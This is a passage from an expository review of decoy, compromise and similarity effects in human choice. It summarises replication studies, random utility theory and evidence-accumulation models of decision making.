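Every figure is significantly above 50%. The researchers also tested each of the 24 combinations of format, layout and order separately, and 23 showed a significant attraction effect after a correction for the number of tests. The remaining combination had an effect in the same direction, with a relative share of 54.4%.

Overall, people chose the target about one and a half times as often as the competitor. Decoys took only about 6% of choices, so the target's share of all choices was about 57%. The two options' shares when each is the target therefore add up to about 113%, compared with 118% for the beers in 1982. Sampling error can't explain a total this far above 100%, so this is strong evidence against regularity.

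But the effect was much smaller than in the earlier study of highlighters and paper towels, where the target's relative share was 80% and 82%. Hasan and colleagues had picked these goods because the effect was so strong, and results picked for their size usually shrink when repeated. Participants also earned 50 cents whatever they chose, and bar graphs still show exact amounts. The study therefore confirms that decoys influence hypothetical choices between simple descriptions, but it doesn't contradict what Frederick and colleagues found with tastes and photographs.

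### When decoys backfire

The attraction effect was weakest in the two orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy. People may be less likely to compare the target with the decoy when the two aren't side by side. Nathan Evans and colleagues had found a more extreme version of this pattern in 2021, when they reanalysed an experiment in which people judged which of three rectangles was largest. The same two orders produced a strong repulsion effect, while three of the other four produced a strong attraction effect. Combining all six orders left only a small attraction effect.

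That may explain some of the conflict over rectangles. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) found all three context effects in judgements of this kind, but the attraction effect was small. According to Frederick and colleagues, even the most effective type of decoy raised the target's share by only about two percentage points, and detecting this took 49 students making 720 judgements each. Frederick and colleagues found no effect when they tried to repeat the result with 179 people making 40 judgements each, but several other teams have since reproduced the effect. Mikhail Spektor and colleagues found that it reverses when the rectangles are not in a row.

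Some repulsion effects are harder to attribute to the display. Yanjun Liu and Jennifer Trueblood (2023) asked people to choose between tasks that differed in length and difficulty, with both attributes given as numbers. They found a weak repulsion effect in every format they tried, so presenting attributes as numbers doesn't always produce an attraction effect.

The evidence on layout is also mixed. In 2019, Andrea Cataldo and Andrew Cohen found an attraction effect when the layout made attributes easy to compare, but none when it presented each option as a whole. Hasan and colleagues found no such difference, even when they looked only at bar graphs like those in the earlier study. They suggest that people in the earlier experiment may have developed shortcuts because they made many more choices. The effect of order looks more dependable because it appeared with numbers, graphs and rectangles.

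### Gigahertz or ratings out of ten

The units of the attributes can matter as much as the format. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024) ran two experiments, with 954 people in the final samples, for *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*. Some people chose between laptops described by processor speed in gigahertz and memory in gigabytes. Others saw the same two features as expert ratings out of 10, and a third group saw overall ratings from two reviewers. The first experiment also included washing machines.

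The second experiment separated the effect of using ratings from the effect of using the same scale. One group saw scores from two reviewers with very different scales, 1.8 to 5.2 and 2 to 36. Another group saw those scores as percentages. The table shows the target's relative share, weighting the two menus equally.

| What people saw | Attraction | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
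| Features in different units | 68.2% | 65.4% |
| Features rated out of 10 | 52.7% | 47.7% |
| Two reviewers' ratings out of 10 | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| Features in different units | 59.8% | 58.1% |
| Features as percentages | 51.2% | 47.3% |
| Two reviewers' scores on different scales | 60.8% | 55.8% |
| Two reviewers' scores as percentages | 50.5% | 46.6% |

Both effects appeared whenever the two attributes had different scales, but neither was detectable when the scales were the same. The use of ratings didn't explain this, because the effects returned when the two reviewers used different rating scales. When both attributes are rated out of 10, people can compare an 8 for speed directly with a 6 for memory, or add the two numbers, but it isn't obvious how to do either with gigahertz and gigabytes.

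However, the apartments, laptops and cars in the 2025 study also had ratings on a shared scale, and there the target's relative share was about 58%. The 2024 figures for features on a shared scale are too uncertain to rule out an effect of that size. In the second experiment, the 95% interval for the attraction effect runs from 39% to 64%. The figures for reviewers' ratings are more precise and do rule out a 58% share. A shared scale therefore seems to weaken the attraction effect but probably doesn't always remove it. The number of choices may matter too, since each person in the 2024 experiments made 120 choices instead of 12.

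### Time to reconsider

An effect on people's immediate choices might not last if they have time to change their minds. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, tested this with options whose value was objectively measurable. They rewarded people for choosing quickly but let them revise their choices afterwards. In the first few seconds, people chose the target disproportionately often. As they revised their choices, the effect shrank considerably or disappeared.

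The attraction effect lasted only when the options were equally good. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) note that almost all studies of the effect use a target and a competitor of equal value. Such studies can detect the effect well, but they may exaggerate how often a decoy would lead someone to choose a clearly worse option.

Having less attention to spare doesn't seem to make people more susceptible to the attraction and compromise effects. In *Context effects on choice under cognitive load*, 96 people made simulated online grocery purchases, choosing from three options that each had a price and a quality score. On half of the trials, they also had to remember a telephone number. They found these trials harder, but both effects were large and about the same size as on the other trials.

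### The compromise and similarity effects

The compromise effect has not faced a challenge on the scale of the 2014 dispute. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Nico Neumann and colleagues found that the effect is stronger when researchers compare two menus of three options than when they compare a pair with a menu of three. In the first design, the third option puts A in the middle on one menu and B in the middle on the other, so one menu shifts choices toward A and the other toward B. Comparing figures from the two designs can therefore be misleading.

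The compromise effect also varies a lot between people. In the first experiment by Hayes and colleagues, some people strongly favoured the middle option and others strongly avoided it, even though the average effect was positive when the attributes had different units. For washing machines alone, the estimate was too uncertain to establish any effect. Chiao-Chien Chang and Hsin-Hsien Liu found in 2008 that the size of the effect also depends on whether the layout encourages people to compare attributes or whole options.

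The similarity effect can be weak when the options are less alike than the two buses. Gaudeul and Crosetto found only a very small effect, which didn't change as people revised their choices. Cataldo and Cohen reversed the effect in 2018 by changing how they presented the options.

The three effects are also correlated. Berkowitsch and colleagues found that the attraction and compromise effects tend to occur together, while the similarity effect tends to be weaker where the other two are stronger. A later study of rectangles found the same pattern. An experiment that fails to find one effect may therefore have created good conditions for another, as the experiment with diluted Kool-Aid perhaps did.

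### Animals and real purchases

Researchers have reported attraction effects in monkeys, cats, hummingbirds, frogs, honeybees and even slime moulds. In Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan's túngara frog experiment, described earlier, the frogs' preference for B over A reversed when a third loudspeaker added call C. Capuchin monkeys, however, showed no attraction effect when Cohen and Santos offered them food rewards in 2017. The positive results make it unlikely that the effect comes only from reading numbers or having to justify a choice, but they don't show how often it influences human shoppers.

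Evidence from real purchases is scarce. Chunhua Wu and Koray Cosguner's 2020 study of an online jeweller may be the best example. Diamonds have standard measures of quality, so a shopper can sometimes find one that is at least as good as another on every measure and costs less. The worse diamond is then a decoy. Wu and Cosguner estimated that shoppers noticed such a pair only 11% to 25% of the time, but that when they did, the better diamond sold at 1.8 to 3.2 times its usual rate. The jeweller didn't assign the decoys at random, and a diamond that dominates another is likely to be good value anyway. The estimated increase therefore depends on how well the model separates the effect of the decoy from the appeal of a low price.

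A decoy is most likely to help its target when people have no firm preference, can easily compare amounts and see the two options side by side. It is least likely to help when people can judge the products for themselves. The middle option tends to gain when the attributes have different units, although some people avoid it. A new option draws the most choices away from a similar one when the two are close substitutes and neither is clearly better.

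## Which kinds of ranking does each effect rule out?

A reliable context effect shows that a third option can change how people choose between two others. Whether it also shows that they lack a stable ranking depends on which of three claims we have in mind:

- A person has a *single ranking* and always chooses the highest-ranked option available.
- A person has a *noisy scale*, with one fixed value for each option, but doesn't always choose the best one.
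- A person or a group has a *fixed mixture* of rankings. Each choice follows one of them, and the proportions are the same for every menu.

A noisy scale is another name for simple scalability, and a fixed mixture is a random utility model.

A strict single ranking fails if someone gives two different answers to the same question. A single ranking that allows indifference does better. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which people made 75 decisions, seeing each of 15 menus five times. About 26% of them chose throughout as if they were maximising one fixed utility, and more than half of those were indifferent between some options.

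Most people are less consistent than that, so the context effects matter mainly for the other two claims.

| Pattern | Can a noisy scale produce it? | Can a fixed mixture produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity effect, as with the buses | No | Yes |
| Compromise effect | Not if it reverses the order of two options | Yes, but only with some odd rankings |
| Attraction effect that raises the target's share | Not if different decoys reverse the order | No |
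| Cycle among pairs | No | Yes, up to a limit |

### A mixture for the buses

No noisy scale fits the bus example, because people choose the car and the blue bus equally often when those are the only options, but not when the red bus is added.

A fixed mixture fits easily:

| Ranking, best first | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Car, blue bus, red bus | 1/4 |
| Car, red bus, blue bus | 1/4 |
| Blue bus, red bus, car | 1/4 |
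| Red bus, blue bus, car | 1/4 |

The car comes first in half of the choices, and each bus in a quarter. Without the red bus, everyone who would have taken it takes the blue one instead, so the car and the blue bus are again split evenly.

The similarity effect here depends on the lower places in the rankings. If the people who liked the red bus best had put the car second, adding the red bus would have drawn choices only from the car. We can therefore infer people's second choices from a similarity effect. The table could describe a town of commuters with different tastes or a single commuter whose mood changes from day to day.

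### Why no mixture raises an option's share

Suppose a ranking puts $x$ first among $x$, $y$ and $z$. It must also put $x$ first when $z$ is missing. Every ranking that leads to $x$ being chosen from the three options therefore leads to the same choice from the pair. Some other rankings may lead to $x$ only from the pair, namely those with $z$ first, $x$ second and $y$ third. So

$$p(x,\{x,y\}) - p(x,\{x,y,z\}) = \text{share of rankings in the order } z, x, y.$$

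A share can't be negative, so adding $z$ can't make $x$ more popular. The same argument works for menus of any size, so every fixed mixture obeys regularity.

With three options, regularity is also enough to guarantee that some mixture of rankings fits the data. The choice shares from the three pairs and the full menu determine the shares of all six rankings through equations like the one above. If regularity holds, none of these six shares is negative, so they form a mixture that fits. With four or more options, the choice shares must satisfy further inequalities for a mixture to fit.

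In the pen experiment, 36% of people chose the Cross pen over $6, and 46% chose it when an unattractive pen was also on offer. If these figures were exact, the share of people who rank the unattractive pen first, the Cross pen second and the money last would have to be minus 10%. At least 10% of people would have to take the money when offered only the money and the Cross pen, but take the Cross pen when offered all three, which no fixed ranking allows.

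But with 106 people in one group and 115 in the other, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 23, so a fixed mixture could have produced the pen data. The beer experiment and the large registered report provide much better evidence against a fixed mixture.

Adding ordinary noise doesn't allow the mixture to violate regularity. If everyone follows Luce's rule with her own fixed weights, each person's choice probabilities obey regularity, and so does their average. Rieskamp and colleagues prove this for mixed logit models.

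The pen figures are compatible with a noisy scale, because people chose the money more often than the Cross pen on both menus. Using two decoys tests the noisy scale more strictly. People chose the $1.80 beer more often than the $2.60 beer with one decoy on the menu, and less often with the other. If a single person's choice probabilities reversed like that, no noisy scale could fit them.

### The compromise effect needs a further assumption

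Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, show that a fixed mixture of rankings can produce a compromise effect. In their example, a basic camera and a mid-range one are equally popular. When a top camera is added, the mid-range camera keeps its half of the choices, while the basic and top cameras get a quarter each. In this mixture, half of the rankings put the mid-range camera first, a quarter put the basic one first, and a quarter put the top camera first, the basic one second and the mid-range one last.

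That last quarter is strange, because people who like the top camera best would have to prefer the basic one to the mid-range one. The compromise effect contradicts a fixed mixture only if we rule out such rankings, which the condition behind the betweenness inequality does here.

An experiment with portable grills, which Simonson and Tversky report, shows how odd the rankings may have to be. Larger grills were also heavier.

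| Cooking area | Menu of smaller grills | Menu of larger grills |
|---|---|---|
| 220 sq. in. | 27% | |
| 280 sq. in. | 44% | 26% |
| 340 sq. in. | 29% | 47% |
| 400 sq. in. | | 26% |

The 280-inch grill was more popular than the 340-inch one when the 280-inch grill was the middle option, and less popular when it wasn't. This is evidence against a single utility scale with random noise, although each group had only about 70 people.

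A fixed mixture of rankings can match both columns. The 340-inch grill was chosen by 47% of people from the menu of larger grills but only 29% from the menu of smaller ones. So at least 18% of people must prefer it to the 280-inch grill but choose the 220-inch grill from the menu of smaller ones. That means at least two thirds of the people who liked the 220-inch grill best would have to prefer the 340-inch grill to the 280-inch one. This is possible, but it's hard to think of a reason for it.

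One version of the compromise effect contradicts a fixed mixture without any such assumption. In the battery experiment, the third battery was out of stock. Unless the list changes what people believe about the batteries, any fixed mixture predicts the same shares for the other two batteries whichever unavailable one is listed, but the shares differed widely.

### What group averages hide

Most of these experiments show different menus to different groups of people and compare how often each group chose each option. These comparisons can be misleading about individuals, because a group can break a rule that all its members obey, as the snack crowd in the first section did.

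Si also finds a cycle in the same snack data. The group preferred M&M's to Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks to Reese's, and Reese's to M&M's, each time by 58% to 42%. This can happen even if no individual has circular preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three options in the order $a,b,c$, a third $b,c,a$, and a third $c,a,b$. Then two thirds prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

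A separate task in this experiment also gave direct evidence that tastes differed. People said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 people gave the same answer every time. Nine of them always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite order.

Differences in taste can't explain everything, though. Suppose 90% of people choose $a$ over $b$, 90% choose $b$ over $c$, but only 60% choose $a$ over $c$. One person who finds $a$ and $c$ hard to compare could have these choice probabilities, but a crowd of people with fixed rankings could not. Someone with a fixed ranking can hold at most two of the three preferences $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$, so the shares of people holding each one can add up to at most 200%. Here 40% choose $c$ over $a$, so the shares add up to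 90 + 90 + 40, or 220%.

Unlike the constant-ratio rule, regularity must hold for a group if it holds for every person in it. So if researchers assign people to menus at random and a decoy raises the target's share by more than chance allows, some individuals must have violated regularity. The group data give a minimum number of violators but don't identify them. An attraction effect in group shares is therefore much stronger evidence about individuals than a similarity effect is.

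### What one person's choices can add

Asking the same person about both menus removes the problem of different tastes. But people often change their answers even when the menu stays the same, so researchers need many answers from each person.

In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2020) asked 141 people to choose six times from each of the 26 menus of two or more options that can be made from five lotteries. One choice was later played for real money. The researchers then compared a fixed mixture of rankings with a model that allowed any choice probabilities, using the full set of inequalities the mixture implies rather than regularity alone.

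For 115 of the 141 people, the data favoured a fixed mixture. The support was usually slight, because even data that agreed perfectly with the mixture would have raised its odds against the rival only about 17-fold. For four people, the evidence against a mixture was strong, at more than 50 to 1. Together, the results strongly suggest that a fixed mixture fits most participants but doesn't fit a few.

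This result is compatible with the attraction effect. Each lottery with a better chance of winning had a smaller prize, so none of the five dominated another and the menus contained no decoys. The experiment suggests that fixed mixtures describe most people well when every option has something in its favour.

Data like these also can't show how a person arrives at her choices. McCausland and colleagues point out that someone who follows one ranking for the first half of the session and another for the second half would produce much the same totals as someone who switches between the two throughout. One participant seems to have changed in roughly this way. In each of the ten pairs of lotteries, this person chose one lottery for a while, then switched to the other and never went back. A good fit also doesn't mean that people consult rankings, since choices made by elimination by aspects fit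 a fixed mixture of rankings too.

### Cycles among pairs are a different problem

People sometimes seem to lack a ranking even when they never see more than two options. The best-known experiment is from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, and used these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
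| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

People saw the chances of winning as sectors of a disc, not as numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore such small differences and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance of winning when the chances differed more. Someone following that rule would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a.

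Eight students chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Six of them showed cycles in the predicted direction, and for five the departure from a transitive order was statistically significant. One student chose each gamble over the next at least 75% of the time, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another described using exactly the rule Tversky had in mind and, when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, said they did not think so but were not sure.

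A cycle like this rules out a noisy scale, because the options' values would have to form a cycle too, which numbers can't do. It doesn't necessarily rule out a fixed mixture, as the voting paradox shows. The student with the 15% figure chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These add up to 215%, slightly more than the 200% a fixed mixture allows, but with 20 choices per pair the excess could easily be chance.

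Tversky wanted to know whether cycles could occur, not how common they are. He had picked the eight students from 18 because their answers in a trial session already leaned toward cycles. Later work suggests that systematic cycles are rare. After reviewing the evidence, Rieskamp and colleagues conclude that such cycles appear reliably only in fairly unusual circumstances. McCausland and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of similar lotteries in which only two of 18 people showed notable evidence of a cycle. In the 2024 experiment with 15 menus, nobody had a strict cycle among three pairs.

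However, the rarity of cycles is little evidence for or against context effects. Suppose someone chooses camera A over B, B over C and A over C, but chooses B when all three are available. Her choices from pairs fit the ranking A, B, C. That ranking wrongly predicts that she will choose A from all three, and an experiment that used only pairs would not reveal the error.

### Mixtures with negative weights

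Yang and Brandenburger arrange these possibilities in a hierarchy. Its levels, from strictest to loosest, are:

1. One definite choice from each menu, with the choices consistent across menus. If there are finitely many options and we observe every menu, this is a single ranking.
2. A mixture of such patterns whose overall probabilities obey Luce's choice axiom.
3. Any mixture of such patterns.
4. A mixture in which some of the weights can be negative.

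The similarity effect separates levels 2 and 3. Under Luce's axiom, the probability of choosing the blue bus from all three options equals the probability of choosing either the car or the blue bus from all three (3/4) times the probability of choosing the blue bus when only those two are available (1/2). The product is 3/8, but the actual probability is 1/4. The average of the rankings in the bus mixture therefore violates the axiom, even though each ranking obeys it on its own.

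The attraction effect rules out level 3 but not level 4. Yang and Brandenburger use bets to explain why level 3 fails. Each menu would have a ticket that pays $1 if a ranking drawn from the mixture puts the Cross pen first on that menu, priced at the pen's share of choices. The ticket for the pair costs 36 cents and the ticket for all three options costs 46 cents. A trader can buy the cheaper ticket, sell the more expensive one and keep 10 cents. She can never lose, because whenever the ticket she sold pays out, the one she bought does too. Choice probabilities come from a fixed mixture exactly when no set of tickets allows a sure profit.

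Negative weights get around the problem. Applied to the pen data, the method gives these weights:

| Choice from money and Cross pen | Choice from all three | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cross pen | Cross pen | 46% |
| Money | Money | 52% |
| Cross pen | Unattractive pen | −10% |
| Money | Unattractive pen | 12% |

The weights add up to 100% and reproduce every share exactly. For example, the Cross pen's share of the pair is 46 − 10, or 36%. But a weight of minus 10% can't be a proportion of people or the probability of drawing a ranking. We therefore can't interpret the weights as how often each ranking guides a choice, and that interpretation made a mixture easy to understand.

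Yang and Brandenburger offer another interpretation, in which a person is like a manager with several agents who would each choose differently. A negative weight on an agent means that the manager dislikes the prospect of that agent taking charge so much that she would have to be paid to bet on it. Here that agent is the one who likes the Cross pen but abandons it for the ugly one. This gives the number a meaning, but it now measures what she wants to avoid rather than how often something happens.

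Allowing negative weights also removes the theory's power to predict, because the theory can then reproduce any choice probabilities over finitely many options, as Serhat Dogan and Kemal Yildiz proved in 2023. Placing the attraction effect at level 4 therefore shows only that it doesn't fit at level 3, unless someone limits which weights can be negative and by how much.

The pen data can also be described without negative numbers. Suppose 36% of people always take the Cross pen, 52% always take the money, and 2% switch from the money to the unattractive pen when it is added. The other 10% take the money when choosing from the pair and the Cross pen when choosing from all three. These groups reproduce the observed shares, but the last 10% aren't following any fixed ranking.

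## What mental process could produce all three effects?

By the 1990s psychologists could explain each context effect, but not all three together. Elimination by aspects produces the similarity effect but never the attraction effect. The 1993 model does the opposite, because it always favours an option with close neighbours. A theory of all three has to make an option less likely to be chosen when a close neighbour is about as good, and more likely to be chosen when the neighbour is clearly worse.

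Most attempts since 2001 to explain all three effects rely on *evidence-accumulation models*, which psychologists first used for perception and memory. In these models, a person gathers evidence about each option moment by moment and chooses one when it is far enough ahead.

### Attention that switches between attributes

*Multialternative decision field theory*, which Roe and colleagues proposed, was the first model of this kind to cover all three effects. Suppose a buyer compares three cars with scores for economy and quality: A at (1, 3), B at (3, 1) and S, which is much like A, at (0.85, 3.2). At each moment she thinks about one attribute, picked at random. The input for each car is its score on that attribute minus the average score of the other two:

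| Attribute she is thinking about | A | S | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.90 | +1.20 | −2.10 |
| Economy | −0.93 | −1.15 | +2.08 |

These inputs update a running preference $P$ for each car:

$$P_i(t+1) = 0.94\,P_i(t) - \sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}\,P_j(t) + \text{input}_i(t+1).$$

Old impressions fade by 6% at each step, and the preference for each car inhibits the preferences for the others with strength $c_{ij}$. This inhibition is strong between similar cars (0.025) and almost zero between dissimilar ones (0.001). The buyer chooses the car she prefers most when her time runs out or, in another version, the first car whose preference reaches a threshold.

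The similarity effect comes from her attention switching between attributes. A and S rise and fall together, so they compete with each other when she is thinking about quality, while B has no similar rival the rest of the time. In simulations, A beats B by 55% to 45% when only those two are available. Adding S lowers A's share to 33% but B's only to 43%.

The attraction effect comes from the inhibition. If S's economy score falls from 0.85 to 0.55, S is no longer competitive, and A's share rises to 61%, more than it had without S. The preference for S falls below zero, and this negative preference, passing through an inhibitory link, raises the preference for A, which is close to S. B is too far away to benefit. When Roe and colleagues switched the inhibition off, adding a dominated car left A's share at exactly 55%.

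The compromise effect also needs inhibition, but for a different reason. A car halfway between A and B gets an input of zero from both attributes, so it has no advantage on average. But it has strong inhibitory links to both extremes, so when some minor feature raises or lowers the preference for the middle car, the preferences for both extremes move the opposite way. The extremes therefore tend to be ahead at the same moments and split those choices.

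Inhibition weakens the similarity effect. Roe and colleagues found many model settings that produce all three effects, but those settings have to balance the effects against one another.

### Bringing back loss aversion

*Loss Aversion and Inhibition in Dynamical Models of Multialternative Choice* (Usher and McClelland, 2004) raises three objections to the role of inhibition. Inhibition is supposed to weaken with the distance between options, yet the main simulations use the same strength between A and the middle car as between A and its near-copy. Neurons also can't fire at a rate below zero, so it is unclear how a suppressed option could boost a nearby one. Finally, inhibition between two options is equally strong in both directions, so it can't explain why 90% of people given either a mug or a chocolate bar refuse to swap it for the other, even though people choosing freely between them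 split about evenly.

Loss aversion explains the refusals, so Usher and McClelland built it into the inputs. Their *leaky competing accumulator* keeps the switching attention and the fading memory. On the attribute a person is thinking about, she compares each option with every rival. An advantage of size $d$ counts as $z = \ln(1+d)$, and a disadvantage of the same size counts as $-(z + z^2)$. The input $I_i$ is the sum of these comparisons plus a constant. Each option's activation $A_i$ then changes as follows:

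$$A_i(t+1) = 0.94\,A_i(t) + 0.06\Big[I_i(t) - \beta \sum_{j \ne i} A_j(t) + \text{noise}\Big].$$

Activations can't go below zero, and the inhibition $\beta$ is the same for every pair of options. The person chooses the option with the highest activation at decision time.

For example, two extreme options might lie at (0.15, 0.85) and (0.85, 0.15), with a middle option at (0.5, 0.5). Comparing two equally good options across both attributes lowers the value of each by $z^2$, because the other terms cancel. The loss is 0.09 when the middle option is compared with an extreme and 0.28 when the extremes are compared with each other. The middle option therefore loses 0.18 in total and each extreme loses 0.37, which produces the compromise effect.

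To produce the attraction effect, a decoy at (0.1, 0.8) replaces the middle option. The target, at (0.15, 0.85), has one distant alternative, while the competitor has two, which lowers its total more. The target wins with a total of −0.18, against −0.47 for the competitor.

A near-copy of the target would hurt the competitor in the same way, which contradicts the similarity effect. The model can still produce the effect because the two similar options do well at the same moments, as in decision field theory. This works only if memory fades. When Usher and McClelland made the model's memory nearly perfect, the dissimilar option's share of choices fell from about 37% to 12%, because its good and bad moments averaged out and only the penalty remained.

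### A race at constant speed

Both models need heavy computer simulation, which makes them hard to fit to data. In *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, Brown and Heathcote (2008) proposed a much simpler process, the *linear ballistic accumulator*. Each option starts with a random amount of evidence and gains more at a speed that varies randomly between choices but stays constant during each one. The first option to reach a threshold is chosen.

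*The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice*, by Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote, added an account of where the speeds come from. An option's speed is a constant plus the sum of its comparisons with each rival. Each comparison adds up the differences on the two attributes, weighting a difference of size $d$ by $e^{-\lambda d}$. Larger differences get less weight because people look longer at things that are hard to tell apart. The rate $\lambda$ can differ between advantages and disadvantages. Before the comparisons, the attribute scores pass through a curve that can favour balanced options.

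An example without the curve shows what each part does. With a target at (4, 6), a competitor at (6, 4), and $\lambda$ set to 0.2 for both advantages and disadvantages, a decoy at (3.4, 6) adds 0.53 to the target's speed and only 0.21 to the competitor's. The target has a small advantage over the decoy and no disadvantage, and the advantage keeps most of its weight. The competitor has a larger advantage over the decoy on one attribute but a large disadvantage on the other, and the two mostly cancel.

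With the same rates, a near-copy of the target at (3.8, 6.2) adds nothing to either speed. The similarity effect appears only if disadvantages lose weight faster than advantages do. If the rate for disadvantages is 0.4, the near-copy adds 0.50 to the competitor's speed and 0.01 to the target's. Trueblood and colleagues suggest that disadvantages lose weight faster because of confirmation bias, as people tend to look for reasons in favour of the option they are considering.

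But the unequal rates give an advantage to options with distant rivals, and so favour extremes. With a third option at (8, 2), the comparisons add 1.43 to each extreme's speed and 0.88 to the middle option's. The compromise effect therefore has to come from the curve, and with a strong enough curve all three effects appear at the same settings. The 1993 model failed because of this same conflict, which an extra component resolves here. Ronayne and Brown (2016), in *Multi-Attribute Decision by Sampling*, object that none of the accumulation models produces all three effects from a single mechanism.

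### Simpler rules

*Pairwise normalisation* does without a race and has no adjustable settings. Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, start from the fact that neurons have a limited range of activity, so the brain tends to encode amounts relative to one another. An option's value sums, over attributes and rivals, its own score divided by its score plus the rival's:

$$V(x,M) = \sum_{\substack{y \in M \\ y \ne x}} \sum_k \frac{x_k}{x_k + y_k}.$$

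Suppose the target is (4, 8), the competitor is (8, 4) and the decoy is (2, 8).

| Comparison | Target | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| With each other | 4/12 + 8/12 = 1 | 8/12 + 4/12 = 1 |
| With the decoy | 4/6 + 8/16 = 1.167 | 8/10 + 4/12 = 1.133 |
| Total | 2.167 | 2.133 |

The target and competitor tie at 1 on their own. Adding the decoy, which scores only 1.7, puts the target ahead. The competitor beats the decoy by more on the first attribute, 8 to 2 compared with the target's 4 to 2, but its fraction is only 0.80 against the target's 0.67. The competitor loses more than that difference on the second attribute. The rule needs added noise to predict choice shares, because without noise even this tiny lead makes the target certain to win.

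A compromise effect can appear in the same way. Adding (14, 2), which narrowly loses to both original options, puts the middle option (8, 4) ahead of (4, 8) by 2.030 to 2.022. But adding (16, 2), which ties with both, gives all three options exactly 2, so the middle one gains no advantage. Adding an exact copy of the target also produces a three-way tie, so the rule has no similarity effect.

This process can also produce cycles of preference. With three attributes, an option rated (3, 2, 1) beats (2, 1, 3), which beats (1, 3, 2), which beats (3, 2, 1), each time with a value of 1.517 to 1.483. Landry and Webb cite a 1954 experiment in which 17 of 62 people showed this kind of cycle when choosing between imaginary spouses, and nobody showed the opposite cycle.

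*Decision by sampling* is simpler still, because people only count how often an option wins a comparison. Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006 that people judge an amount by how many remembered amounts it beats. In Ronayne and Brown's version for several attributes, a person uses the menu to infer what the whole market is like, imagines a few products from it, and gives an option a point for each imagined product it dominates. If two options dominate the same product, one of them, chosen at random, gets the point.

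Near-copies share their points, which produces the similarity effect. A target gets one point for beating the decoy, and the decoy also makes people imagine similar products that the target beats. A middle option does well because people imagine a market centred on the menu. Ronayne and Brown tested this with 1,200 people online. Showing people other products beforehand changed their later choices as predicted, and significantly changed the size of two of the three effects. People's estimates of what the market offered also shifted with the menu. These results support the idea that menus change what people imagine, but they don't show that people then count how many products each option beats.

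### Where the models disagree

The rectangle experiments challenged loss aversion as an explanation. Trueblood et al. asked students which of three rectangles was largest, with height and width as the attributes. The main options had equal areas, and nobody gained or lost anything by choosing one.

| Effect | Favoured option | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction, with the most effective decoy | 51% | 46% |
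| Similarity | 37% | 32% |
| Compromise | 42% | 40% |

The compromise result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance, and later attempts to repeat the attraction result have had mixed success. Still, if the effects do occur when people judge the size of rectangles, they can't depend on the pain of giving something up. A defender of the leaky competing accumulator could keep the formula and say that people give disadvantages more weight than advantages. Trueblood et al. accept that this is possible, but see no reason why people would do so when judging a rectangle's size.

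Another test is to tell people who picked an extreme option that it is unavailable and have them choose again. In decision field theory, the two extremes tend to be ahead at the same moments, so people should usually switch to the other extreme, whereas in the leaky competing accumulator they should switch to the middle. Usher, Elhalal and McClelland ran this experiment in 2008, and people more often switched to the middle. Jared Hotaling and colleagues replied in 2010 that someone who picks an extreme was probably thinking mostly about one attribute, and the middle option is second best on that attribute. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test.

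Berkowitsch and colleagues found that people who showed stronger attraction and compromise effects tended to show a weaker similarity effect. All three models can explain this pattern, so it does not tell us which is right. In decision field theory, it would appear if inhibition were stronger in some people than in others, because inhibition strengthens the attraction and compromise effects but weakens the similarity effect. In the leaky competing accumulator, differences in loss aversion would produce the same pattern. In the race model, a larger gap between the two rates strengthens the similarity effect and weakens the compromise effect. The correlations do count against the idea that some people are more easily swayed by context in general.

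All three models also predict that the attraction and compromise effects grow as people deliberate. Jonathan Pettibone found this in 2012 when he gave people between two and eight seconds to look at the options. Trueblood and colleagues then found that the similarity effect grows with time too, but people may have been guessing under their shortest time limits. With one second to compare three criminal suspects, students got 40% of the easy questions right, while guessing would give 33%. But in Gaudeul and Crosetto's experiment, the attraction effect shrank as people revised their choices, which none of the models predicts without some further change in how people compare the options.

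### Which pairs people compare

Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence of the process, and it suggests that people compare options in pairs. In a 1975 study that Landry and Webb cite, people compared three options at once only about 2% as often as they compared two. This fits badly with decision field theory, in which people compare each option with the average of the others. The other models use pairs but usually include every pair, whether or not the person looked at it.

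*A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm* (Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan, 2026) describes an experiment that controlled the comparisons directly. Participants saw three blurred options. They clicked to reveal two, clicked on the one they thought better, and could repeat this as often as they liked before making a final choice. When the options were ordinary consumer products and every pair was available, 40 people showed a small attraction effect, and the target's relative share was 54.6%.

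In the next experiment, 20 people looked for the option whose two bars had the greatest total length. On each trial, one of the three buttons didn't work. Before the final choice, the computer showed each option alone long enough to equalize total viewing times.

| Blocked comparison | Target's relative share |
|---|---|
| Competitor and decoy | 57.2% |
| Target and competitor | 52.0% |
| Target and decoy | 42.0% |

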